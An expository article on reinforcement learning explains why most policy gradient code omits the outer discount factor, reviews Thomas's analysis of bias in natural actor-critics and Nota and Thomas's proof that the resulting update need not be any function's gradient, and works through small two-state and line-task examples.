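# Policy gradient implementations whose updates are not the gradient of any objective

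## What a policy gradient is and where the discount factor enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, with its success measured by a number called the reward. Policy gradient methods, one of its main families, use a rule for acting, called the policy, that has adjustable parameters. Each method runs the policy for a while, then adjusts the parameters in a direction meant to raise the expected reward. Researchers train game players, simulated robots and language models this way. The gradient of a function is the vector that points in the direction of the function's steepest increase. The update in most code leaves out a discount factor that the theory requires, and Nota and Thomas (2020) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that in some tasks the resulting update is not the gradient of any function.

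### States, actions and returns

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At time step $t$, an agent in state $s_t$ takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state. The probability of each possible new state depends only on the current state and action. In many tasks the steps fall into episodes, such as single games or trips through a maze. An episode ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, and the next one starts afresh. Other tasks continue without end.

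The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The parameters $\theta$ of a neural network policy are the network's weights. Unlike a lookup table with separate entries for each state, a network uses the same weights in every state, which is called parameter sharing. A change that improves behaviour in one state therefore usually alters behaviour in others.

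Two totals can serve as the goal. The undiscounted return is the plain sum of an episode's rewards. The discounted return shrinks a reward's weight by a factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, for each step of delay. Averaged over the randomness of policy and environment, they are

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} r_t\Big], \qquad J_\gamma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

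Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end. At $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 100. In episodic tasks, the reason for discounting is mostly practical. It is hard to estimate how one action affects rewards hundreds of steps later, and a discount shortens the horizon the estimate has to cover. But the discounted return often doesn't match what people want. It counts a chess win on move 80 for less than one on move 40, although both are equally good, and Nota and Thomas remark that it corresponds to few real-world tasks. Some papers therefore leave the discount out of the objective. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025), for instance, maximizes the undiscounted return and treats $\gamma$ as a setting of the algorithm, accepting some systematic error in exchange for less noise.

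The value $V_\gamma(s)$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state $s$ onward. The action value $Q_\gamma(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the first action is $a$. The advantage $A_\gamma(s,a) = Q_\gamma(s,a) - V_\gamma(s)$ is how much better that action is than the policy's average action in that state. In all three, discounting starts from the present step, so a reward ten steps ahead gets the weight $\gamma^{10}$ whether the present step is the first in the episode or the five-hundredth.

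In large tasks, these values aren't known exactly, so many methods learn an estimate of them alongside the policy. The policy is called the actor, and the learned estimate of future reward that guides it is called the critic.

### The theorem and its two discounts

The oldest of these methods is REINFORCE. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, considered networks that receive a reward $r$ after each random output, and gave the update

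$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $b$ a baseline, for example the average reward so far. The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the change in parameters that makes the action just taken more likely. A reward above the baseline pushes the parameters along that vector and a reward below it pushes them back. Williams proved that when all parameters share one learning rate, the average of this update is exactly $\alpha$ times the gradient of the expected reward. There was also a version for episodes, with a single reward at the end, and no discount appeared in it.

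Rewards that arrive throughout an episode, with a discount on them, needed a more general result. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, supplied it as the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla J_\gamma(\theta) = \sum_s d_\gamma(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q_\gamma(s,a), \qquad d_\gamma(s) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s).$$

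The weights $d_\gamma(s)$ are the discounted state distribution. They record how often the policy visits each state, with later visits counting for less. (They do not sum to 1, but that is a matter of scale.)

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the proof as a recursion. The derivative of the starting state's value with respect to $\theta$ has two parts. One comes from the change in action probabilities in that state, and the other is $\gamma$ times the same derivative one step later. Expanding each later derivative in the same way multiplies by another factor of $\gamma$, so a state reached after $k$ steps is weighted by $\gamma^k$. Summing these weights over all visits gives $d_\gamma$.

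The formula contains no derivative of the state distribution, even though a change in the policy also changes which states the system visits. The derivative isn't needed because the action value of a step already includes the value of the states the action leads to. This makes the theorem usable, since a program can estimate the gradient by running the policy, recording what happens, and averaging.

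Written as such an average over episodes, and with the advantage in place of the action value, the theorem becomes

$$\nabla J_\gamma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t A_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The swap doesn't change the average gradient estimate, because it subtracts a number that depends only on the state, and the probabilities of the actions in a state always sum to 1. It can also reduce the noise a good deal.

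The discount factor now appears twice. Inside $A_\gamma$, it shrinks rewards more the further they are from the current step. The factor $\gamma^t$ in front, called the outer discount, shrinks the whole contribution of step $t$ more the further that step is from the start.

Both are needed because the discounted return measures every delay from the start of the episode. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and an action at step 90 secures a reward of 1 at step 100. Seen from step 90, the reward is worth $0.99^{10}$, about 0.90. Its contribution to $J_\gamma$ is $0.99^{100}$, about 0.37, and the missing ratio is $0.99^{90}$, the outer discount at step 90. An observation in *Group Policy Gradient* leads to the same factor in general: one can fold the discount into the rewards, replace $r_t$ by $\gamma^t r_t$, and treat the problem as undiscounted. The rewards that follow step $t$ then sum to

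$$\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^k r_k = \gamma^t \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} r_k,$$

which is the outer discount times the usual discounted sum from step $t$.

### The update in the code

Most implementations keep the inner discount and drop the outer one. On average, over episodes from the current policy, they move the parameters along

$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} A_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

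the mismatched update. In a program the difference is a single multiplication. Here `V` is the critic, and the loop runs backwards through an episode of `T` steps:

```
G = 0
update = 0
for t = T-1 down to 0:
    G = r[t] + gamma * G               # inner discount
    advantage = G - V(s[t])
    direction = grad_log_pi(a[t], s[t])

    update += gamma^t * advantage * direction    # theorem
    # update += advantage * direction            # most code

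theta += alpha * update
```

The learning rate cannot make up for the missing outer discount, because the discount falls steeply over an episode instead of scaling every step equally. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the theorem gives step 100 a weight of about 0.37 and step 1000 a weight of about 0.00004, while the code gives both a weight of 1. In an episode of a thousand steps, the first hundred account for 63 percent of the total weight under the theorem and 10 percent in the code.

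*Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the same omission in terms of states. Many programs store the steps of recent episodes in a buffer and draw training batches from it uniformly, so a late step in an episode is as likely to be drawn as an early one. The average is therefore taken over the undiscounted state distribution, whereas the theorem uses the discounted one. Averaging over the buffer instead of summing over each episode also divides $F$ by the mean episode length, which changes the size of the update at a given $\theta$ but not its direction.

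Implementations omit the outer discount for a practical reason. With it in place, behaviour late in an episode hardly affects the update, so a robot that has to keep walking for a thousand steps gets almost no training on the last few hundred. *Classical Policy Gradient* (Thomas, Jordan and colleagues, 2019) says that programmers typically drop the factor because including it leads to poor performance, as does the other consistent choice, $\gamma = 1$. At $\gamma = 1$ both discounts disappear and $F$ is exactly the gradient of the undiscounted return. For any smaller $\gamma$, $F$ uses the discounted return to estimate how good an action is, but weights each step as the undiscounted return does. In general it is the gradient of neither, which leaves open whether it is the gradient of some other function.

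### When a field of directions is a gradient

$F$ is a vector field that assigns to each setting of the parameters the average update there. It is a gradient field if there is a single function whose gradient equals $F$ at every point. With two parameters, this function can be pictured as the height of a landscape, where each update points in the steepest uphill direction and has a length equal to the slope.

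The word "single" matters because each update does follow the gradient of some loss. Deep learning software builds a loss from the batch of experience just collected, treats the batch and the critic's estimates as constants, and differentiates the loss. But the next batch comes from a changed policy and gives a different loss. Nota and Thomas therefore distinguish the gradient of a fixed-batch loss from the vector field that arises as the policy changes along with its data.

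One can check whether a vector field is a gradient without knowing the function it would be the gradient of. The check uses a sum along a path: for each small step, multiply the step's length by the field's component in the direction of travel, then add the results. If the field is the gradient of a height function, this sum is the height gained, so it depends only on where the path starts and ends, and it is zero around a closed loop. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Gradient Fields and Exact Differentials* (2007) lists three equivalent properties for a continuous field in the plane: being a gradient, having sums that do not depend on the path between two points, and having zero sum around every closed loop.

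The standard example of a field that is not a gradient has the arrow $(-y, x)$ at the point $(x, y)$, so its arrows circle the origin counterclockwise. On one counterclockwise trip around the circle of radius 1, the arrow always points in the direction of travel and has length 1, so the sum is the circumference, $2\pi$. A landscape with these slopes would have to rise all the way around and still end at its starting height, which is impossible. A training process that followed this field would never settle, because each step of size $\alpha$ multiplies the distance from the origin by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, and the parameters drift slowly outward as they circle.

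Checking every loop is impossible, but for smooth fields a local test does the job. If $F$ is the gradient of $f$, then its components are $F_i = \partial f / \partial \theta_i$, and the order in which one takes second derivatives does not matter. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial \theta_i} = \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial \theta_j} \quad \text{for every pair } i, j.$$

For the rotating field, the two cross-derivatives are 1 and $-1$, and XYZ Homework's *Multivariable Calculus, Interactive Edition* uses their difference of 2 to show quickly that the field is not a gradient. The similar-looking field $(y, x)$ is the gradient of $xy$, and both of its cross-derivatives are 1. A field with one unequal pair at one point cannot be the gradient of any function on any region around that point. If all pairs agree everywhere and the parameter space has no holes, the field is the gradient of some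 function. Nota and Thomas applied this test to $F$ in a task with two states and two parameters.

With only one parameter, any continuous update $F$ is the gradient of some function, namely the running integral $f(\theta) = \int_0^\theta F(u)\,du$. There is no pair of parameters whose cross-derivatives could differ, and any closed loop retraces its own path, so the update integrates to zero around it. But $f$ need not be related to the return and may well rise where the return falls, so its existence is little evidence that training helps.

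### Climbing without following a gradient

A field that fails the test can still give an ascent direction for a function, meaning a direction that has a positive inner product with the function's gradient. Sutton and colleagues note that small enough steps in such a direction improve the function.

The function $-(x^2+y^2)/2$ is a hill with its top at the origin and gradient $(-x, -y)$. Adding the rotating field gives $(-x-y,\; x-y)$. The cross-derivatives are again $1$ and $-1$, so this field is not the gradient of any function. Its inner product with the hill's gradient is $x^2+y^2$, which is positive everywhere except at the top, so small steps along the field spiral up to the top. An update that fails the cross-derivative test may therefore still work, but it lacks a guarantee that true gradients have. If the function is bounded, the step sizes are suitable and the noise is well behaved,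 standard theorems ensure that a true gradient shrinks to zero as training goes on. For a field that is not a gradient, convergence needs a separate argument.

Even REINFORCE can have an average update that is not the gradient of any function. Williams allowed each weight its own learning rate and proved that, with positive rates, the average update has a positive inner product with the gradient of expected reward wherever that gradient is not zero, so a small enough step along the average update raises expected reward. If the rates are equal, the average update is a multiple of the gradient. With two constant rates $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the cross-derivatives of the average update are $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ times the same second derivative. A gradient's cross-derivatives must be equal, so the average update is generally not a gradient when the rates differ. Dividing each parameter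 by the square root of its learning rate gives new coordinates in which the same update is a gradient again.

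## Natural actor-critics, where the missing factor was first analysed

The effects of the missing outer discount were first analysed closely in the natural actor-critics, a family of methods developed partly for robot control. In the technical report *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Thomas (2012) showed that two of these methods, NAC-LSTD and eNAC, do not follow the gradient their developers had claimed. The developers had presented both as ways to maximize the discounted return, and their convergence guarantee depends on that claim. A revised version of the report, Thomas (2014), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

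### Natural gradients

The ordinary gradient depends on the units in which one writes the parameters. If a parameter is a length and a programmer switches from metres to centimetres, the gradient component shrinks by a factor of 100, and a step along it changes the actual length by 10,000 times less. Kakade (2002), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, proposed measuring the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's action probabilities. The direction of steepest increase under this measure is the natural gradient,

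$$\tilde\nabla J = G^{-1}\nabla J, \qquad G = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \psi(s,a)\, \psi(s,a)^\top,$$

where $\psi(s,a)$ is short for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ and $d(s)$ is the weight of each state in the objective. The matrix $G$ is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how sensitive a probability distribution is to its parameters. In one of Kakade's two-state tasks, the ordinary gradient hardly trained the state that the policy rarely visited, and the natural gradient reached the best policy ten million times sooner.

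When $G$ is invertible, the natural gradient is an ascent direction for $J$ and is zero exactly where the ordinary gradient is zero. It usually fails the cross-derivative test, as REINFORCE does with unequal learning rates, but it still has $J$ as its objective. The useful test for a natural actor-critic is therefore whether its update, multiplied by $G$, is the gradient of some function.

Kakade also proved that a program can get the natural gradient without computing $G$. It uses a critic of the form $f_w(s,a) = w \cdot \psi(s,a)$, with one weight per policy parameter, and fits $w$ to the action values by least squares. At the best fit, the derivative of the squared error is zero, which gives

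$$G\,w = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)\, \psi(s,a) = \nabla J.$$

So $w$ is the natural gradient, and the program can add a multiple of the critic's weights directly to the policy's parameters.

In *Natural Actor-Critic*, Peters, Vijayakumar and Schaal (2005) built practical algorithms on this result, and Peters and Schaal (2008) published a journal article with the same title. NAC-LSTD fits the critic by least-squares temporal differences, a regression that compares the values of successive states. The episodic version, eNAC, fits the critic using one equation per episode. Peters and colleagues took the discounted return as the objective and wrote that, with suitable settings, the fitted weights are guaranteed to converge to the true natural gradient.

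### How the bias got in

The regression gives the natural gradient only if it weights states as the objective does. For the discounted return, a visit at step $t$ should have weight $\gamma^t$, but NAC-LSTD weights every visit equally. With exact action values, its regression coefficients $w$ therefore solve $\bar G w = F(\theta)$, where $\bar G$ is the Fisher information with equally weighted visits and $F$ is the mismatched update. The parameters can stop changing only where $F(\theta) = 0$.

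Thomas traced the error to the paper in which Sutton and colleagues proved the policy gradient theorem. The paper covers two goals, the average reward per step in a task that never ends and the discounted return from a fixed starting state, and uses one symbol, $d^\pi(s)$, for the state weights in both. The symbol means the long-run share of time spent in each state for the first goal and the discounted state distribution for the second. Sutton and colleagues remark that states sampled by following the policy yield an unbiased estimate of the gradient, and they suggest training the critic on such states. The estimate is unbiased for the average reward, and for the discounted return when $\gamma = 1$. For smaller $\gamma$, the samples lack the outer discount. Peters and Schaal recognized this training scheme as a form of temporal-difference learning and replaced it with a least-squares equivalent,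 which kept the equal weighting.

Thomas's pseudocode multiplies step $t$'s contribution to the regression by a factor $f(t)$. Setting $f(t) = \gamma^t$ removes the bias that results from $f(t) = 1$. Another way to remove it is to end each episode at random, with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step, and treat the shortened episode as undiscounted. Step $t$ is then kept with probability $\gamma^t$, so the weights are right on average, but the program throws away much of its data.

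### A task on a line

Thomas used a small task to compare the policies that the two versions end up with. The state $s$ starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 per step, whatever the agent does, until the episode ends at 1. The action $a$ is a number, and the reward is $-(a-s)^2$, so the best action is always $a = s$. But the policy has only one parameter, $\theta$, and in every state it draws its action from a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and a small fixed variance $\sigma^2$. The best $\theta$ is therefore a compromise among 100 states, and it depends on how much weight each state gets.

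The expected reward at step $t$ is $-(\theta - s_t)^2 - \sigma^2$, and its slope in $\theta$ is $-2(\theta - s_t)$. The discounted return therefore peaks at a weighted average of the states,

$$\theta^*_\gamma = \frac{\sum_t \gamma^t s_t}{\sum_t \gamma^t}.$$

At $\gamma = 1$ this is 0.495, which Thomas rounds to 0.5. At $\gamma = 0.995$ the last step has about 0.61 times the weight of the first, and the optimum falls to 0.453. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the first few steps have nearly all the weight, and the optimum is 0.01.

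The mismatched update depends on the advantage of each action. Since the next state is the same whatever the agent does, an action affects only its own reward. All later rewards cancel out of the advantage, and $\gamma$ disappears with them. What remains is

$$F(\theta) = \sum_{t=0}^{99} -2(\theta - s_t) = -200\,(\theta - 0.495).$$

This is the gradient of the undiscounted return, and it is zero at 0.495 for every $\gamma$. The Fisher information is a positive constant here, so dividing by it changes the size of the steps but not the point where the update is zero.

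Thomas's experiments supported this analysis. They tested NAC-LSTD, INAC (a similar algorithm that its developers had openly presented as biased) and eNAC2 (Thomas's reworking of eNAC). The biased versions all settled near 0.5 at each of the three discount factors. The corrected algorithms found the discounted optimum, as did a simple hill-climbing search used as a control.

The original eNAC settled at a different point whenever $\gamma$ was below 1. Thomas suspected an additional bias but did not identify it. A possible explanation is that the algorithm, as Peters and colleagues printed it, predicts each episode's discounted return $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ from the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t \psi(s_t,a_t)$. Least squares multiplies the two sums together, so on the line task step $t$ gets the weight $\gamma^{2t}$. eNAC would then apply the outer discount twice, rather than omit it, and settle at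 the optimum for $\gamma^2$.

| $\gamma$ | Discounted optimum | Resting point without $\gamma^t$ | Resting point of eNAC as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| 0.995 | 0.453 | 0.495 | 0.413 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.495 | 0.003 |

At $\gamma = 0.995$, the bias lowers the discounted return only slightly. Leaving aside the constant loss from exploration, the return is about $-6.62$ at the biased resting point and $-6.49$ at the optimum. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the figures are $-0.47$ and $-0.0004$. But the biased answer is much better when measured by the undiscounted return, which is about $-8.3$ over an episode at $\theta = 0.495$ and about $-31.9$ at $\theta = 0.01$. The bias therefore helps a programmer who picked $\gamma = 0.5$ only to make the critic easier to learn.

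The mismatched update does so well here because actions don't affect later states. In any episodic task of that kind, $F$ is the gradient of the undiscounted return, however many parameters the policy has. When actions do affect later states, $\gamma$ no longer cancels out of the advantage.

### The average-reward interpretation

Biased natural actor-critics give late visits the same weight as early ones. Thomas therefore argued that they behave more like methods for maximizing the average reward per step in a task that never ends. Call this average $\bar J(\theta)$, and let $\bar d(s)$ be the long-run share of time the policy spends in state $s$, which Thomas assumes does not depend on the starting state. The argument begins with an identity that Thomas credits to Kakade's work of 2001:

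$$\bar J(\theta) = (1-\gamma) \sum_s \bar d(s)\, V_\gamma(s).$$

It holds because, if the system starts in a state drawn from $\bar d$, every later state has the same distribution. The expected reward is therefore $\bar J$ at every step, and the discounted sum is $\bar J/(1-\gamma)$. The right-hand side equals the average reward for any $\gamma$ below 1, even though it contains discounted values.

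A change in $\theta$ alters both the values and the time spent in each state. The product rule gives

$$\nabla \bar J = (1-\gamma)\sum_s \bar d(s)\,\nabla V_\gamma(s) \;+\; (1-\gamma)\sum_s V_\gamma(s)\,\nabla \bar d(s).$$

Thomas's Lemma 1 shows that the mismatched update, now averaged over $\bar d$, is exactly the first sum:

$$\sum_s \bar d(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q_\gamma(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_s \bar d(s)\, \nabla V_\gamma(s).$$

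The proof uses the same recursion as the policy gradient theorem, in which the derivative of a state's value includes $\gamma$ times the expected derivative at the next state. If the current state is drawn from $\bar d$, the next state has the same distribution, so the average derivative is the same at both. Subtracting $\gamma$ times this average from the average leaves the factor $1-\gamma$.

The biased algorithms therefore leave out the second sum, which measures the gain from spending more time in valuable states. If

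$$\sum_s V_\gamma(s)\, \nabla \bar d(s) = 0,$$

nothing is missing, and the biased direction equals the natural gradient of the average reward. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the two directions could also agree up to a positive factor other than 1.

The 2014 version notes that the condition holds when the policy has no influence on the distribution of states. The line task becomes such a case if a new run starts whenever the last one ends. But in most reinforcement learning problems, an agent acts partly to reach better states. A robot's movement determines its next posture, and a chess move determines the next position. In such tasks the sum is zero only if the gains from visiting some states more often happen to cancel the losses from visiting others less. Training follows the average reward throughout only if this happens at every parameter setting along the way.

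A task with two states, A and B, shows how wrong the direction can be when the condition fails. In A, staying pays 1 and moving to B pays 0. State B pays 3 and always leads back to A. Staying forever earns 1 per step, and moving at every chance earns 1.5. If the only parameter is the probability $p$ of moving, the average reward is $(1+2p)/(1+p)$. Its slope, $1/(1+p)^2$, is always positive, so moving more often is always better. The mismatched update works out to

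$$\frac{2\gamma - 1}{(1+p)(1+\gamma p)}.$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, this approaches the true slope. It has the right sign for any $\gamma$ above one half, but below that it is negative, and training ends with a policy that always stays in A, which gives the lowest possible average reward. If the payoff is larger but takes hundreds of steps to arrive, the same reversal can happen at $\gamma = 0.99$.

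The missing sum also approaches zero in general as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because $(1-\gamma)V_\gamma(s)$ approaches $\bar J$ in every state and the changes in $\bar d$ add up to zero. How close to 1 the discount has to be depends on how long an action's effects last. The average-reward interpretation is therefore a fair approximation of training when the discount is high and the effects are short-lived. It is not a general theorem, although the paper on SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), a popular later algorithm, cites Thomas as if it were.

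Thomas's proof also doesn't cover episodic tasks. An episode that ends stays in the terminal state, so in the long run $\bar d$ puts all its weight on that state and the average reward is zero for every policy. The episodic case remained open until the proof by Nota and Thomas.

Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Incremental Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, presented four algorithms designed to maximize the average reward, with convergence proofs. Thomas points out that the biased form of NAC-S, a faster algorithm from the same report, becomes one of their algorithms if it updates the policy at every step and its critic learns from average-reward errors instead of discounted ones.

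### Why programmers leave the factor out

Thomas did not recommend the corrected algorithms for general use, because with the outer discount restored they waste most of the late data. The waste can be measured with the usual formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the weights $\gamma^t$ in a very long episode, this gives $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, which is 199 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 3 steps at $\gamma = 0.5$. If every step is about equally noisy, an episode of 10,000 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ gives an estimate roughly as precise as 199 equally weighted steps would, whereas the biased version uses all 10,000.

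Some of this waste comes from the objective itself. On the line, the late states never occur early in an episode, and the discounted return gives almost no credit for acting well in them, so any method that maximizes it has to ignore most of what happens there. But if the early states come up again later, the late data contain useful information about them. Thomas suggested that off-policy methods, which can learn from data gathered under a different distribution, might recover it. Until someone managed that, Thomas considered the unbiased algorithms "of little practical value" and recommended them only where maximizing the discounted return is essential. *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (2023) is more critical of the bias and warns that an update that does not emphasize early rewards may lead to a worse policy.

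Thomas proposed that people who keep the biased version treat $\gamma$ as a setting of the critic, since the average reward does not depend on it. Value estimates converge faster with a small $\gamma$, while a large one tends to produce smoother values that a simple critic can represent more easily. But where actions affect later states, $\gamma$ can also determine which policy training reaches. In the task with states A and B, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.6 to 0.4 reverses the direction of training.

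## A two-state task in which the update is no function's gradient

Thomas did not settle what the mismatched update does in episodic tasks where actions affect later states. Nota and Thomas partly answered this. Their theorem, as worded in October 2026, is that for every discount factor below 1 there is an episodic task in which $F$ is not the gradient of any differentiable function on any region of the parameter space, however small. The proof needs only two states and two parameters. Earlier versions worded the theorem as if it held in every task, which was too strong, since $F$ is the gradient of the undiscounted return on Thomas's line task.

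### The missing part of the gradient

The proof starts by rewriting $F$ in terms of state values. This is Lemma 4.3 in the paper:

$$F(\theta) = \sum_s \rho(s)\,\nabla V_\gamma(s), \qquad \rho(s) = \Pr(s_0 = s) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 1} \Pr(s_t = s).$$

The starting state has full weight here, and each later visit has weight $1-\gamma$. These weights work because the gradient of a state's value includes a contribution from every later step, and the contribution from $k$ steps later has a factor of $\gamma^k$. Step 2 of an episode therefore enters the sum three times, with factor $\gamma^2$ through the value of the starting state, $(1-\gamma)\gamma$ through the value of the state at step 1, and $1-\gamma$ through the value of its own state. These factors add up to 1, as do the factors for every other step. Dropping the outer discount gives every step the same weight of 1.

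The undiscounted return uses the same weights:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_s \rho(s)\, V_\gamma(s).$$

This holds because the expected reward at any step is the value of the present state minus $\gamma$ times the value of the next one. In the sum over an episode, every state after the first appears once with factor 1 and once with factor $-\gamma$, which leaves $1-\gamma$. The product rule then gives

$$\nabla J = \underbrace{\sum_s \rho(s)\,\nabla V_\gamma(s)}_{F} \;+\; \sum_s V_\gamma(s)\,\nabla \rho(s).$$

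This is the episodic counterpart of Thomas's result for the average reward. The mismatched update again omits the second sum, which is the gain from changing how often the policy visits each state. The update still accounts for some later consequences of actions, because $V_\gamma$ includes the discounted rewards that follow from reaching a better state, and the second sum adds the rest.

*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) proves that the second sum is at most a constant times $1-\gamma$, but the constant depends on the task and can be very large when episodes are long.

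The lemma also explains when $F$ fails the cross-derivative test. Differentiating it once more gives

$$\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial \theta_i} = \sum_s \rho(s)\,\frac{\partial^2 V_\gamma(s)}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j} + \sum_s \frac{\partial \rho(s)}{\partial \theta_i}\,\frac{\partial V_\gamma(s)}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

Swapping $i$ and $j$ leaves the first sum unchanged but usually changes the second. If the policy does not affect which states are visited, $\rho$ is constant, so the second sum is zero and $F$ passes the symmetry test. $F$ can fail only if there are at least two parameters that differ in how they affect visits and values.

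### The two-state task

An episode starts in state $s_1$, where action $a_1$ leads to state $s_2$ and action $a_2$ ends the episode. Both actions give a reward of 0. In $s_2$, action $a_1$ gives a reward of 1 and action $a_2$ gives 0, and both end the episode. The policy has one parameter per state. It chooses $a_1$ with probability $p = \sigma(\theta_1)$ in $s_1$ and $q = \sigma(\theta_2)$ in $s_2$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function.

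The agent earns the reward only if it picks $a_1$ twice. The undiscounted return is therefore $pq$, and the discounted return is $\gamma pq$ because the reward comes one step after the start. The values of the two states are $V_\gamma(s_1) = \gamma pq$ and $V_\gamma(s_2) = q$. The weights are $\rho(s_1) = 1$ and $\rho(s_2) = (1-\gamma)p$. Putting these into the lemma gives

$$F_1 = \gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2), \qquad F_2 = \gamma\,\sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2) + (1-\gamma)\,\sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2) = \sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2).$$

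The update combines components of two different gradients. $F_1$ is the partial derivative of the discounted return with respect to $\theta_1$, while $F_2$ is the partial derivative of the undiscounted return with respect to $\theta_2$. At $s_1$ the reward is one step away, so the critic multiplies it by $\gamma$. At $s_2$ the reward is immediate, so the critic does not discount it, and the update has no outer factor of $\gamma$ to discount the second step.

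The cross-derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial F_1}{\partial \theta_2} = \gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2), \qquad \frac{\partial F_2}{\partial \theta_1} = \sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2),$$

and they differ by $(1-\gamma)\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2)$. The slope of the logistic function is positive everywhere, so for $\gamma < 1$ the two are unequal at every point, and no function on any region has $F$ as its gradient. That completes the proof.

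A closed loop makes the contradiction easier to picture. Nota and Thomas argue from the derivatives alone, but their formulas give the sum along any path. A small change in $\theta_1$ changes $p$ by $\sigma'(\theta_1)$ times as much, so moving $p$ by $dp$ adds $\gamma q\,dp$ to the sum, and moving $q$ by $dq$ adds $p\,dq$. Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and lead the two probabilities around the rectangle whose sides lie at 0.1 and 0.9:

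| Side of the rectangle | Sum along it |
|---|---|
| $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while $q = 0.1$ | $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.072$ |
| $q$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while $p = 0.9$ | $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.720$ |
| $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1 while $q = 0.9$ | $-0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = -0.648$ |
| $q$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1 while $p = 0.1$ | $-0.1 \times 0.8 = -0.080$ |
| Whole loop | $0.064$ |

The parameters are back where they started, but a height function with these slopes would have risen by 0.064. For any loop, the net gain is $1-\gamma$ times the enclosed area, here $0.1 \times 0.64$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the same loop gains 0.0064, and the gain disappears only at $\gamma = 1$.

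### Training succeeds there anyway

Nota and Thomas use this task only to prove the theorem. Their formulas also determine where training would end, and the answer is harmless. The inner product of $F$ with the gradient of the undiscounted return $pq$ is

$$\gamma\,\big(\sigma'(\theta_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2)\big)^2 + \big(\sigma(\theta_1)\,\sigma'(\theta_2)\big)^2,$$

which is always positive. The discounted return is $\gamma$ times the undiscounted one, so for $\gamma$ above 0 the update is an ascent direction for both. Both components of $F$ are positive everywhere, too. Each step makes $a_1$ more likely in both states, and with ordinary step sizes both probabilities approach 1, which is the best policy by either measure. (At $\gamma = 0$ the first component vanishes. The agent then learns what to do in $s_2$ but never learns to go there more often.)

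The update in this task is the gradient of the discounted return with a learning rate $1/\gamma$ times as large for the second parameter. Williams's REINFORCE with unequal learning rates had the same property, and the same remedy works here. Multiplying $\theta_2$ by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ makes the update an ordinary gradient in the new coordinates. The example proves the theorem, but it is a very mild failure, since at $\gamma = 0.99$ the two learning rates differ by one percent. Adam, the optimizer in much deep learning code, rescales every component of the update by far more than that.

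### Training to the worst policy

In the paper's second, more worrying example, the agent makes two choices that affect its reward, and a single parameter sets the probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$ of choosing $a_1$ in every state. At the first choice, the reward is 1 for $a_1$ and $-1$ for $a_2$. At the second, it is $-2$ for $a_1$ and 2 for $a_2$. A final reward arrives one step later and depends only on the second choice, with 100 for $a_1$ and $-100$ for $a_2$.

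Nota and Thomas set $\gamma = 0$. The discounted return then includes only the first reward and equals $2p-1$, while the undiscounted return includes every reward and equals $198p-99$. Both increase with $p$, so the agent should always choose $a_1$ to maximize either return.

With $\gamma = 0$, the critic credits each action with its immediate payment and nothing else. The first choice contributes $2p(1-p)$ to the update. The second contributes $-4p(1-p)$, because $a_2$ pays 4 more than $a_1$ at that moment. The final step contributes nothing, since by then both actions have the same result. The total is

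$$F(\theta) = -2p(1-p),$$

which is negative at every finite $\theta$. Training therefore drives $p$ toward 0. The discounted return falls to $-1$ and the undiscounted return to $-99$, and these are the lowest values that any setting of the parameter can give.

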